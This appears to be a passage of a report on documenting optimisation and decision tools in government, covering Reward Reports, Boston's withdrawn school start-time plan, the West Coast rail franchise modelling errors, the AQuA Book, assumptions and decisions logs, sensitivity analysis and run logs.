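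With the numbers filled in, a reader can work out how the controller trades speed against following distance. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and one self-driving car is only half a second behind the next vehicle, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.05, or 19.95. Traffic would have to speed up by only 0.05 metres per second to cancel the penalty for the short gap, and a safety engineer might well object to that. The template includes a question about how designers chose the scaling, but the sample entry contains only the answer that stakeholders agreed on the parameters. There is no justification for the scaling value of 0.1, which is probably the number that most needs one.

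The changelog is more convincing. Caltrans starts using the controller in January 2021 and agrees to review it with the cities of Oakland and Berkeley every six weeks. In February engineers find that it performs worse than in simulation, and lengthen the stretch of road in the model from 500 to 800 metres. In April officials notice that the controller is delaying diesel vehicles. They add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but leave the reward unchanged, because accidents and drivers' complaints have not risen. In May they record a large fall in diesel traffic at the exit. In June residents near Emeryville, a neighbouring city, complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials consult the earlier entries, connect the complaints to the controller and set up a taskforce.

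A model card for the controller could have been accurate without mentioning the harm, which fell outside the area the designers had modelled. The written history helped the officials find the cause, but they had known about the diesel problem for ten weeks. The report set no numerical threshold for acting on the problem and left the agencies to agree later what counted as a significant change. A threshold set in January might have prompted action in May, before the residents complained.

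The sample also contains an error of the kind that auditors find in real files. The section on known failures dates the first record of the diesel problem to version 0.3, but the changelog dates it to version 0.4. Long documents that repeat facts easily become inconsistent.

Gilbert and colleagues expect Reward Reports to be most useful for systems that learn from data and whose actions take effect automatically. They mention school bus scheduling as optimisation that often does not depend on data in this way. Flood-defence planning is similar, since a council runs the tool a few times, debates the results and builds something once. Most of the Reward Reports template still applies, but it has no separate entries for each constraint and its effect, the optimality gap or the best rejected options.

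### A one-page card for optimisation tools

The card below combines the problems that Laufer and colleagues identify with the most relevant parts of the Reward Report, and adds the reruns that were informative in the flood example. It is not an established template. The sample entries assume that the council chose the damage goal and the requirement to protect 6,000 people.

| Entry | What to record | Flood-defence example |
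|---|---|---|
| Decision and decision-maker | The choice, the tool's recommendation, who decides and whether they can depart from it | Which schemes to build. The tool recommends B and C. The full council decides and may choose another plan |
| Objective and weights | The formula, its units, every weight, and who chose them, when and why | Maximise damage avoided, in pounds. People have no weight in the score. The cabinet chose this goal in March, before the first run |
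| Constraints | Each limit, who set it and when, and the best plan without it or with a different limit | Budget of £10m: with £11m, A and B (£24m, 6,000 people). At least 6,000 people, added by councillors in May: without this, A and C (£22m, 5,000 people) |
| What was left out | Effects, groups and options missing from the model, and why | Disruption during building, for lack of data. Grants for flood-proof doors, because another team runs them |
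| Solver and optimality gap | The software or method, and how far the plan could be from the best possible | An analyst checked all eight combinations, so the gap is zero |
| Best rejected options | The closest alternatives, their scores and what ruled them out | A and C protects 1,000 people too few. A and B costs £1m too much |

An affected resident could understand most of the argument from the third and last rows, which show that the requirement reduces the damage avoided by £6 million and that another £1 million would remove the conflict. The dates in the second and third rows also show that councillors added the requirement two months after the cabinet chose the goal. They may have had a good reason, but a resident would know to ask for it.

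A real tool may have thousands of constraints, so rerunning it without each one in turn would be impractical. Analysts could group the routine ones, such as pipe capacity, and separately test those that reflect a policy choice or rule out a better-scoring plan. If many near-optimal plans exist, they should list several rejected options. Details of the data and assumptions belong in other records, which the card can cite.

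Officials who can override a tool should also see the card. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the people who set a service's long-term goals from those who oversee individual decisions. In its example, an employment service uses software to recommend training for job seekers, and caseworkers make the final decision. Managers may want the service to help certain groups gain qualifications as well as to get people into work. A caseworker who knows only about getting people into work could override sensible recommendations. In the paper's experiment on a standard dataset, overseers could change the results considerably even when they could override only a limited number of recommendations.

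### Boston's school start times

Boston is a harder case because its schools used optimisation on two related problems and only one of the plans survived. In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won the school district's competition to improve its bus system. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the work and explains the mathematics in a technical appendix.

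The first problem was to plan bus routes for fixed school hours. The researchers' method assigns pupils to stops, joins the stops into trips and then links the trips so that one bus can serve several schools. It produced a plan with 530 buses, compared with 650 in the district's manual plan. The district cautiously removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved about $5 million, and the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the district used the method for two years in a row.

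The second problem was choosing the start times. Most schools still used times from 1990, and 74% of high-school students started before 8am, although research links early starts to poor health and lower achievement among teenagers. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later. Start times also affected transport costs, because a bus can serve more schools if they start at different times.

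The researchers gave each possible timetable a penalty for every aim it failed to meet. In simplified form, the tool minimised:

η₁C₁ + η₂C₂ + … + ηₖCₖ

Each C is the penalty for one aim, and each η is its weight. Bertsimas and colleagues state that the school district determined the aims and the weights. After consulting the public, the district chose four main aims: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and transport savings that it could spend in classrooms. It also wanted the results to be fair across the city. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district chose one.

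The new timetable did well by its own measures. It would cut the share of high-school students starting before 8am from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4pm from 33% to 15%. In December 2017 the Boston School Committee, which governs the district, unanimously approved the policy behind the timetable. The district then announced new hours for 105 of its 125 schools, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018).

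Parents objected at once to the planned start times. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, describes the dispute in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15am instead of 9:30am, and some families faced three different bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan. In a letter to families, quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017), he wrote that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

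The tool could have taken disruption into account. The technical appendix shows how to penalise any change from a school's current hours, and lists this among the options the researchers explored with the district. Limiting disruption was not one of the four main aims, however, and the plan changed the hours of 84% of schools. A card would have required the district to state how much weight it gave to keeping existing hours, if any. Analysts could then have rerun the tool with, say, a rule that no school could move by more than an hour, and published the effect on the other aims. Goodman suggests that such a plan might have won more support but would have been less equitable.

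Outsiders could have completed only part of the card. The aims were public, and the researchers released their routing code. But the appendix's formula for start times shows the weights as symbols, without numbers. The researchers attribute the weights to "the school district" and "policymakers", without naming anyone a parent could ask. They mention constraints such as keeping large neighbouring high schools from finishing at the same time, but do not say how each one affected the timetable.

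One broken promise may have come from treating a constraint as an objective. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile or autistic pupils. WBUR's *BPS reschedules start times parents push back* (2017) reported that one such school, the Henderson, would start much earlier. Parents could not understand why. In the appendix, the priority for schools with many special-needs pupils is part of the weighted score, so gains elsewhere could outweigh it. A constraint could have ruled out an early start at the Henderson. The published accounts do not establish that the weighting caused the early start, but a list of constraints would have let parents check whether the promised exception was among them.

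The entry for what was left out might have been the most valuable. The district had surveyed parents and staff about start times, but response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged pupils. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that the survey could not establish whether poorer families wanted different hours because of their work. Two civil rights organisations later opposed the plan on closely related grounds, arguing that low-income households had less flexibility and would find it hard to adjust. The district's analysis had found that the plan would spread the popular starts between 8am and 9am almost equally across the main racial and ethnic groups. That finding did not answer the objection, because the same new start time may be much harder for one family than for another.

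The solver entry would have stated that neither the start-time method nor the routing method was guaranteed to find the best answer. To choose start times, the tool picked a few schools at random, found their best hours while holding all the others fixed, and repeated this until it stopped finding improvements. The researchers found that this worked well on invented school districts. They call the routing method's distance from the best answer an open question. They nevertheless label the district's chosen timetable "Optimal" in their comparison of scenarios. At most, this meant the best timetable found for the weights the district had chosen, which is much less than parents might take the word to mean.

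Opinions differ on whether a better explanation would have saved the plan. Joichi Ito, then at MIT, argued that people would have thought the new schedule better on the whole if they had understood what the algorithm was optimising for. Goodman thinks more explanation might have helped, but that too many families may have found the changes unacceptable however the district explained them. The objections from civil rights groups support Goodman's doubts, because these groups represented people the plan was supposed to help. Parents also had practical objections that had little to do with understanding the formula. One father told WHDH that a 2pm finish would have made it very hard for his wife to return to work (*Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*).

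A card would probably have been more useful before the vote than after it. The district held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people, but according to Goodman it did not explain effectively how the hours would change or let families try out the model. A draft card showing the missing weight on disruption would have given people at those meetings something specific to debate. Parents would also have needed the proposed hours for their own child's school. The hours for every school would not fit on a one-page card, so the district would have had to publish a draft timetable with it.

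## Recording assumptions and testing how much they matter

In the flood-defence example, scheme A would avoid £15 million of damage. That figure depends on an engineer's estimate that the river has a 2% chance of flooding the scheme's site in any year. A resident who sees only the £15 million cannot question the 2%, so the council needs to record the estimate in an assumptions log.

The Government Analysis Function's AQuA Book recommends that the record of each assumption describe it, quantify its effect and reliability, give its date and the reason for it, and name the people who made it and signed it off.

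In *Energy security and net zero modelling*, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) publishes a template that its teams use to record assumptions. It has space for each assumption's source, method and update dates, and teams can flag higher-risk assumptions. An assumption can be a number or a choice of method, such as how to extend a trend. In *Quality Assurance Guidance for models* (2025), DESNZ also tells reviewers to look for unstated assumptions, such as that people make rational economic decisions. If a reviewer cannot tell what a formula is doing, it probably contains an unstated assumption.

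### The West Coast rail franchise

The AQuA Book grew out of a failure in 2012, when the UK's Department for Transport ran a competition for the right to operate trains on the West Coast Main Line. In August it announced that it intended to choose First over the rival bidder Virgin, but in October it cancelled the competition because of serious technical flaws. The official account is the department's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012). Sam Laidlaw, who wrote it, sat on the department's board and could not compel anyone to produce documents, but the inquiry team interviewed all 14 officials who attended the most important meeting.

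The flaws concerned a loan that the department could require a rail franchise company's owners to promise the company, which has little money of its own and may collapse in a recession. Under the method the department had given bidders, officials would run each bid through a model with 500 economic scenarios, then raise the loan until the risk of default was within the department's limit of 4.4%, or 22 of the 500 scenarios.

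In one error, officials read the model's loan figures, which were in 2010 prices, as cash amounts that already included inflation. At 3% inflation, £100 million in 2010 prices equals about £156 million 15 years later. The inquiry found that this mistake understated the loans by nearly 50%.

The wrong assumption was the elasticity, the percentage change in revenue for each 1% change in national income. The model used 1.4, but the department had told bidders that it would use 1.8 when it adjusted their revenue forecasts. If national income falls by 5%, revenue falls by about 7% with an elasticity of 1.4 and 9% with 1.8. With 1.8, some loans would have had to be two to three times as large as the department requested. Without larger loans, the default rate could have been about 30%.

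Both figures came from the same industry handbook, and 1.4 was from the later version, so the model's figure was not necessarily the worse one; the problem was that they were inconsistent. The inquiry's appendices (Department for Transport, *The Laidlaw Inquiry Report*) show that the draft franchise agreement contained a third figure, 1.25, which officials had derived from 1.4. A single log entry for the elasticity would have put all three figures in one place.

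Several checks could have caught the errors:

- Officials said they had reviewed the model internally, but the inquiry found no documents describing the review and no record of a model audit.
- The analysts who built the model seem to have thought that checking whether its results made sense was not their job.
- A team appointed to criticise the plans in November 2011 examined stations, train services and the commercial offer, but apparently not the loans.
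- The department had used outside financial advisers on most earlier franchises, but this time it relied mainly on its own staff.
- Internal auditors reviewed the committee that would set the loans in May and June 2012, and gave it a rating of "substantial" assurance.

The model was also not designed for the loans. Analysts had built it to work out how the department and the operator should share the risk of a recession. The inquiry could not establish exactly when officials decided to use it for the loans, or how senior those officials were.

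An internal department paper, probably from January 2012, warned that a stronger link between national income and demand would require loans too large for bidders to provide. Writing an assumption down is therefore not enough if the decision-makers never see it.

A good log would not have prevented everything that went wrong. On 27 June 2012 the committee set the loans by its own judgement instead of using the published method. It required an extra £140 million for First's bid and £40 million for Virgin's. Officials later told the minister that the calculation kept the risk of default at 4.4%. The inquiry took no view on whether another bidder would have won without the flaws.

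### From the Macpherson review to the AQuA Book

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for parliament, reached a similar verdict. Its *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) found that quality assurance was inadequate and roles were unclear. According to its *Financial modelling in government* (2022), the competition's collapse led HM Treasury, the finance ministry, to review how the whole government produced and used models.

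HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), led by the ministry's most senior official, Nicholas Macpherson, made eight recommendations. One was that every important model should have a single named senior owner, who does not have to be a specialist. Before anyone uses the results, the owner confirms that the checks were adequate, that users understand the major assumptions and limits, and that the use is appropriate. If the owner cannot confirm these points, nobody should use the model until the problems are fixed.

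This rule might have helped with the West Coast franchise. An owner would have had to confirm that the committee understood the elasticity and the units, and could not honestly have done so.

A working group formed after the review wrote the first AQuA Book, published in 2015. The second edition, from 2025, has more on how much checking a model needs, what to do about black boxes, and what to tell the people who rely on the results. All three affect the assumptions log.

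**Proportionate checks.** All analysis needs some independent checking. It needs more when errors are likely or could do serious damage, and when the analysis is complex, uses new methods or has large effects on the public. The National Audit Office's *Framework to review models* (2016) reproduces a chart from the Macpherson review that ranges from written guidelines and developer testing for simple, low-risk models to an external audit for complex models behind major decisions. The rail model was new, complex and important, so it belonged at the top of this scale. A check by a second officer may be enough for a decision about one night's gritting.

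**Black-box models.** The Government Analysis Function defines a black box as a model whose workings people cannot see, easily understand or briefly explain. This includes most AI, but even a simple optimisation tool could count if the supplier's contract keeps its workings secret. Before anyone builds or buys a black-box model, the analyst and the commissioner should discuss whether it suits the problem. The analyst should then assess the data, including any used to pre-train the model, and test the model on data that was not used to design it. Analysts should also consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and decide when to retrain the model. Subject experts have to examine the outputs more closely because nobody can follow the steps that produced them. The approver is responsible for confirming that the team has dealt with the risks and ethical concerns.

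An analyst can still complete much of an assumptions log for a black box, because changing an input and observing the output doesn't require seeing inside it. The supplier's simplifications are harder to find, and if the supplier will not disclose them, the log should list them as unknown. A department that hires a contractor remains accountable for meeting the AQuA Book's requirements.

An **assurance statement** briefly describes the checks carried out and the known limits of the analysis. If time ran out for some checks, the statement should include that. DESNZ requires its version to cover at least the decision the analysis will inform, the checks, the main remaining risks, and a reasoned conclusion on whether the model is fit for purpose. DESNZ's *Analysis and Evidence Quality Assurance (QA) Report* (2025), the form for recording this, has separate spaces for approving the plan of checks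 and for clearing the finished analysis, each with a date.

DESNZ also scores its models against a weighted checklist, with a target of 90% for business-critical models and 85% for others. The score helps find neglected models, but it should not replace the statement, because a model could score 90% and still have one wrong assumption that reverses its recommendation.

### Four kinds of assumption

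Different assumptions need different evidence. The table gives an example of each kind from the flood-defence tool and the West Coast model.

| Kind | Flood defences | West Coast | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Number of people living behind each flood wall | Elasticity of 1.4, from an industry handbook | Who measured it, how and when? |
| Forecast | 2% yearly chance of a flood at A's site | National income, from a forecast made in March 2011 | How accurate were earlier forecasts? |
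| Structural simplification | Halving the chance of a flood halves the damage avoided | National income affects revenue through a single elasticity | Would a different structure change the answer? |
| Value choice | A weight of £3,000 for each person protected | Default in no more than 4.4% of scenarios | Who chose it, and did they have the authority? |

The boundaries are not sharp. An elasticity estimated from past journeys becomes a forecast once analysts assume it will hold for the next 15 years. The date of a forecast also matters. The draft franchise agreement used a forecast of national income from March 2012, a year newer than the one in the model, although the inquiry thought this made only a small difference to the loans.

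Value choices are the easiest assumptions to mistake for technical details. A discount rate, for example, is a value choice because it determines how much future benefits count today. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* (2013) sets a rate of 3.5% a year for the first 30 years of costs and benefits, and lower rates after that. At 3.5%, avoiding £1 million of flood damage in 30 years' time counts as about £356,000 today.

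Part of the discount rate reflects the idea that an extra pound is worth less to richer people, and that people in the future will probably be richer. The elasticity of marginal utility measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. HM Treasury cites published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 but uses 1.0. In the standard formula, analysts multiply the elasticity by the expected growth in income. If growth is 2% a year, changing the elasticity from 1.0 to 1.5 raises the discount rate from 3.5% to 4.5%. The £1 million then counts as about £267,000.

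An analyst who preferred 1.5 could cite a respectable source to show that it is plausible, but somebody who answers to the public has to approve the choice of how much today's taxpayers should spend on people in 2056. HM Treasury sets the rate for central government. It commissioned an independent review after stakeholders raised concerns about its approach (HM Treasury, 2025), and published the conclusions with its response in June 2026 (HM Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, 2026). A log entry should therefore give the date of the guidance as well as the rate.

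The same reasoning applies to the £3,000 weight in the flood tool. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* is a guide to comparing options, not a source of government objectives or policy decisions. The councillors should sign off the weight, though an engineer can sign off the chance of flooding.

The 4.4% limit on defaults was also a value choice, because it determined how much risk of a failed franchise the public would bear. The limit appeared in a paper for a programme board in February 2012. The department then left it out of the final guidance to bidders, although it seems to have told at least one bidder roughly what the limit was.

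### A log entry for scheme A

The entry below assumes that the council wants to avoid as much damage as possible for £10 million, with no requirement about the number of people protected. The people, dates and range are fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The river has a 2% chance of flooding A's site in any year. This figure affects A's site alone |
| Kind | Forecast |
| Effect | At 2%, A avoids £15m of damage and the tool recommends A and C. Below 1.2%, it recommends B and C |
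| Reliability | Low. The river gauge has only 25 years of readings, and the engineer's range is 1% to 3% |
| Date and reason | 12 February. The best estimate from the gauge nearest the site |
| Made by | The council's drainage engineer |
| Signed off by | The head of flood risk, 20 February |
| Next review | After the next winter's readings, or if the goal, budget or any requirement changes |

The 1.2% is a switching value, the value of a parameter at which the recommended option changes. Both leading plans include scheme C, so the plan with A and C is better only while A avoids more damage than B, which avoids £9 million. Each percentage point of flood chance adds £7.5 million to the damage A avoids, so A and B are equal when the chance is 9 ÷ 7.5, or 1.2%.

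The engineer's range includes the switching value of 1.2%, so the recommendation could be wrong, but the switching value does not show how much a mistake would cost. If the true chance is 1%, A avoids only £7.5 million, and the council is £1.5 million worse off with A and C than with B and C. If the true chance is 2%, the council is £6 million worse off with B and C. If the council thinks both chances are equally likely, A and C is still the better choice.

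The figure matters because it affects only A's site. Suppose the engineer had overestimated rainfall across the whole valley, and every scheme would avoid only half as much damage. A and C together would then avoid £11 million and B and C £8 million, so the recommendation would not change.

The effect of an assumption also depends on the rest of the problem. If councillors later require the plan to protect at least 6,000 people, the tool recommends B and C whether the chance of a flood at A's site is 0.5% or 5%. The entry would still list 1.2% as the switching value, so it needs a review when a requirement changes.

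### Testing assumptions one at a time or together

In the simplest form of sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes one input, holds the others fixed and records the result. DESNZ suggests changing each input by 5%, 10% and 20% in both directions, then by 50% and 100% to see whether the model breaks. The results are easy to explain, and the method finds switching values like the 1.2%.

Testing assumptions by standard percentages can miss realistic errors. Lowering A's flood chance by 20% leaves A's benefit at £12 million, so the tool still recommends A and C. An analyst who stopped there might call the plan robust, although the engineer thinks the chance could be 50% lower. In the real West Coast case, a 20% test of the elasticity would not have reached the figure in the department's own guidance, because going from 1.4 to 1.8 is an increase of about 29%. DESNZ also tells analysts to choose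 reasonable changes for each variable, and this should take priority over the standard percentages.

Testing assumptions one at a time also misses the effect of combined changes. Suppose the flood chance at A is 1.5%, which lowers A's benefit to £11.25 million, and B avoids £11.7 million of damage, 30% more than expected. Neither change alone alters the recommendation, but together they make B and C the better plan.

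The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) explained why in *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis*. If each side of a box represents the range of one input, tests that start at the centre and change one input at a time never leave the largest ball that fits in the box. With two inputs, this is a circle that covers 79% of a square. With ten inputs, the ball fills only about 0.25% of the box, and the tests provide almost no information about the rest.

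Global sensitivity analysis changes all the uncertain inputs together. An analyst gives each a range, runs the model many times with random values from those ranges, and works out how much of the variation in the result comes from each input. A common measure for input Xᵢ and result Y is:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The denominator is the total variance of the result, a measure of how widely it spreads. The numerator is the part of that variance that comes from Xᵢ alone. If the shares for all the inputs add up to less than 1, some of the variance comes from inputs acting in combination.

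The flood tool is simple enough to do this by hand. Let a and b be the damage that schemes A and B avoid, in millions of pounds. Choosing A and C then avoids a − b more damage than choosing B and C. Suppose a could be anything from 7.5 to 22.5 and b anything from 6 to 12, with every value equally likely and no connection between the two. Their variances are 18.75 and 3, so uncertainty about A accounts for 86% of the variance in a − b. B and C is the better plan in about 11% of cases. If the council can afford one more survey, it should probably study the flood chance at A.

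These results depend heavily on the ranges, which are themselves assumptions. They also depend on treating a and b as unrelated, although a wetter climate could raise both.

More seriously, the calculation doesn't vary costs. A and C would use the entire £10 million budget. If A costs 5% more than expected, the pair costs £10.3 million and the tool recommends B and C instead. If the combined cost is as likely to be above the estimate as below it, A and C has a 50% chance of exceeding the budget, whereas varying the benefits gave only an 11% chance of a different recommendation. Even a global analysis can miss the most fragile assumption if analysts don't vary it.

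### Auditing the framing, and the trouble with caveats

Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2013) took this argument further in *What do I make of your latinorum?* They proposed sensitivity auditing, which examines a model's numbers and also how and why people built it. An auditor looks for unstated assumptions and checks whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty to suit a purpose. The auditor also asks whether the model answers the right question, and whether people who see the problem differently would have built a different model.

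No test of the chance of flooding would show that the council had left grants for flood-proof doors out of the tool. Similarly, a perfect sensitivity analysis of the rail model might have found the problem with the elasticity, but it would not have tested whether the department should use that model to set loans at all, which is the first question an auditor of the framing would have asked.

People who share an assumption are unlikely to notice it, so outsiders can help identify it. The Macpherson review praised the 2050 Calculator, which the UK's energy department built to let people explore ways of cutting emissions. The department published the model with its assumptions, asked the public for evidence and worked with hundreds of stakeholders. HM Treasury reported that experts around the world checked the work for free. This account comes from the government, which was proud of the project.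 A council's flood tool would also attract far fewer volunteers.

The main objection to sensitivity auditing is practical. A problem can be framed in endless ways, and a list of them all would be useless to a councillor with ten minutes to read it. In *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (Government Actuary's Department, 2025), a contributor to the book writes that readers need enough caveats for honesty but not so many as to confuse them.

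First's bid for the West Coast franchise shows how an important assumption can be overlooked even when it is recorded. The bid assumed faster revenue growth in the first year than the department did. The record that came with First's model included this assumption, but only briefly and without explaining its significance. The department's technical adviser, Atkins, did not notice how much it mattered until 22 June 2012, about two days after officials had told the bidders what loans to expect. Atkins then revised its calculations for all the bids, partly because of this assumption, and the loan calculated for Virgin fell from about £72 million to zero.

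A short list can also fail. From May 2012 the board overseeing the rail programme saw only one to three risks for each project, while many others stayed on a longer register. Shortening the list could not have helped with the risk of calculating the loans incorrectly, because that risk was never on it. The inquiry found no sign that the project team had considered it before 22 June.

It is better to keep a full log for auditors and give decision-makers a short list, ordered by how easily each assumption could change the recommendation. For the flood tool, the list would start with the cost of A and C, because the plan leaves no money for overruns. The chance of flooding at A would come next, with its range and switching value. The damage that C avoids could stay in the log, because both leading plans include C.

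## Recording how the decision was made and later changed

The card and the assumptions log describe the problem the council gave its flood-defence tool, but they do not record what people did with the answer. A resident who wants to challenge the choice needs to know whether councillors followed or rejected the recommendation, and why.

### One decision from request to result

The table follows the invented flood decision through eight steps. In this version, councillors see the tool's recommendation and choose something else.

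| Step | What to record | Flood-defence example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who asked for the analysis, when, and what they wanted to know | 4 March. The cabinet asks which schemes avoid the most damage for £10m |
| Options | What the tool compared, and what people ruled out beforehand | All eight combinations of three schemes. Grants for flood-proof doors left out |
| Version and inputs | Which version ran, when, and with which data, assumptions and constraints | 3 June. Version 1.2, which adds the councillors' requirement to protect 6,000 people |
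| Output | The recommendation and the closest alternatives | B and C, which costs £9m, avoids £16m of damage and protects 7,000 people |
| Review | Who checked the work, what they found and what changed | 10 June. An analyst from a neighbouring council recalculates every combination and finds no errors |
| Sign-off | Who confirmed that the analysis was fit to use | 17 June. The head of flood risk |
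| Decision | What the decision-makers chose, and their reason for any departure | 8 July. The full council raises the budget to £11m and chooses A and B, because spending £2m more than on B and C avoids £8m more damage |
| Result | What happened, compared with what the analysis assumed | Two years later. The walls cost £11.4m, and the river gauge has two more years of readings |

If the minutes said only that the council approved A and B, a reader might assume that the tool had recommended this plan. The councillors' reason also depends on a separate run of the tool with a budget of £11 million. The analyst has to log that run too, with its date, because a run made after the vote cannot have been the reason for it.

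Recording the result is the easiest step to forget, because the project team has usually moved on by then. The result can also be hard to judge. If the river has a 2% chance of flooding A's site in any year, there is an 82% chance of no flood there in the first ten years. The council can check its assumptions much sooner against building costs and gauge readings.

### The decisions log and the four roles

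The Government Analysis Function's AQuA Book recommends keeping a decisions log that records each choice, its date, the reasons for it, and who made it and signed it off. The log includes choices made during the analysis and those that come from the person who requested the analysis.

An entry for the requirement to protect 6,000 people might give the date as 14 May and the reason as a concern that a goal measured in pounds favoured expensive homes. It would name the committee that proposed the requirement and the meeting at which the council agreed to it. A log like this would have made it obvious that the reason for Hertfordshire's salting threshold was missing. The AQuA Book's guidance does not include recording rejected alternatives, but an organisation should probably add them.

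The AQuA Book also divides responsibility for an analysis among four roles. A team can fill a role, but one person is accountable for it.

| Role | Main duties | Flood-defence example |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Signs off a specification of the question and its limits, then uses the analysis only as specified | The cabinet, through its chair |
| Analyst | Plans the work, carries it out, tests it and logs any change to the plan | The council's own analyst |
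| Assurer | Reviews the analyst's tests, adds others where needed and reports errors | The analyst from the neighbouring council |
| Approver | Scrutinises the work of both and gives evidence of approval, such as the minutes of a meeting | The head of flood risk |

The approver approves only the analysis, while the full council decides on the flood walls. If a file uses "approved" for both, readers could think that an official chose the plan or that councillors checked the arithmetic.

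The AQuA Book allows one person to hold several roles in quick or simple work, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. This rule is mandatory, whereas an organisation can depart from much of the book's other advice if it explains why. The rule makes sense because someone who has misread a figure, as officials did with the 2010 prices in the West Coast rail model, may well misread it again when checking. A small council with only one analyst would have to find an assurer elsewhere. The Government Analysis Function suggests that departments in this position exchange reviewers or pay for an independent review.

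### Reviewability and traceability

The AQuA Book is mainly about making analysis fit for purpose, but a court or regulator may also want to know how officials used the analysis. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that organisations should keep enough records for an outsider to review the whole process, from the first proposal to the effects of each decision.

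The idea comes from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public body's decision usually examines how the body made it, not whether the outcome was right. The court asks whether the body considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and whether it left the decision entirely to someone else. A judge could put these questions to the flood council without understanding how the tool searches for the best plan. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so an organisation that wants officials' reasons on file has to ask for them.

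Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages, and suggest records for every step:

- Commissioning covers defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and buying products or services. Records include contracts, tender documents and minutes of the meetings where people discussed the system.
- Model building covers collecting and preparing data, then training and testing the model. Records include methods that developers tried and discarded.
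- Decision-making covers putting the system into service, using it and dealing with the consequences. Records include staff training, what the system showed to users, and how the organisation told people about a decision.
- Investigation covers audits and disclosures. Records include who received which information, when and on what legal basis.

When a system is in use, it is essential to record what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the manual. Suppose a council's procedure requires a second officer to check every gritting decision, but that officer signs the whole week's forms on Friday. The written procedure would look sound, and only the times of the signatures would reveal the problem.

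Cobbe and colleagues suggest that records should be relevant to the likely forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will read them. They do not want organisations to record everything. Huge files are expensive, may expose private details and can make the important facts hard to find. This approach is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the organisation under review, which may dismiss an awkward record as disproportionate. Cobbe and colleagues also acknowledge that putting the framework into practice needs more research.

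Even a full set of records is hard to use if nothing connects them. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll describes traceability as a link between how people built a system, what it did, and the purposes and human decisions behind it. In the flood tool, the line of code that sets the minimum at 6,000 people should include the number of the matching entry in the decisions log, and that entry should cite the council's minutes. An auditor could then start from the code and find out who wanted the rule, or start from the minutes and check that the analyst entered the rule correctly.

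### What run logs can prove

A run log automatically records each use of a tool, typically with the time, user, version, inputs and output. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 87% of respondents said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47% said it also kept some records by hand.

An auditor can use a complete, unaltered run log to establish what the flood tool recommended on 3 June and which constraints were in force. The auditor can then rerun the same version with the same inputs to check that it gives the same answer. Logs can also reveal patterns across many cases. For example, they might show that a benefits officer accepted 200 recommendations in an hour, or one every 18 seconds, which leaves little time to read each file.

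However, the log does not show why the officer agreed. The officer might have trusted the tool blindly, followed a manager's orders, or read all the files the day before. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish automatic records from those that need human input, and give a user's reasons for acting as an example of what automatic logging misses.

A box for reasons helps only if officers fill it in honestly. Officers who must explain themselves only when they depart from a recommendation can clear a queue fastest by agreeing. If they must explain every decision, many will paste in the same sentence each time. An organisation could ask officers to explain every departure and a random sample of agreements. In some cases, it could also ask them to record their own view before they see the tool's recommendation.

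Logs are harder to interpret when the tool is an AI agent, software that chooses and carries out the many steps of a task itself. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes levels of logging for agents. With a basic log, an investigator can put the steps in order, which most monitoring software already allows. With a fuller log, the investigator can change one step and replay the rest with the same random choices, which is the only way to establish which step caused a decision. The paper finds that no provision of the EU's AI Act requires records detailed enough for such a replay.

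Suppose an agent collecting costs for the flood tool uses an old quotation of £7 million for scheme A instead of the correct £6 million. With a £10 million budget and no requirement on how many people to protect, the tool then recommends B and C. An investigator could find the old quotation in an ordered log but could not be sure from the log alone that it changed the recommendation. Replaying the run with £6 million gives A and C, which shows that it did. If the requirement to protect 6,000 people applies, the replay gives B and C at either price, so the mistake made no difference.

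### Keeping the records up to date

A correct record can be wrong a month later because developers have retrained the model or an analyst has updated a price. It can also become wrong if the world changes while the software stays the same. The Government Analysis Function calls this data drift, where a model trained on past cases becomes less accurate as current cases diverge from them.

Version numbers can track deliberate changes as long as each number always refers to the same thing. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes an AI system whose developers tested it before release. The field for the tested version was empty in all 14 test records. The only surviving identifier was the same for two different releases, so nobody could tell from the records which release had passed.

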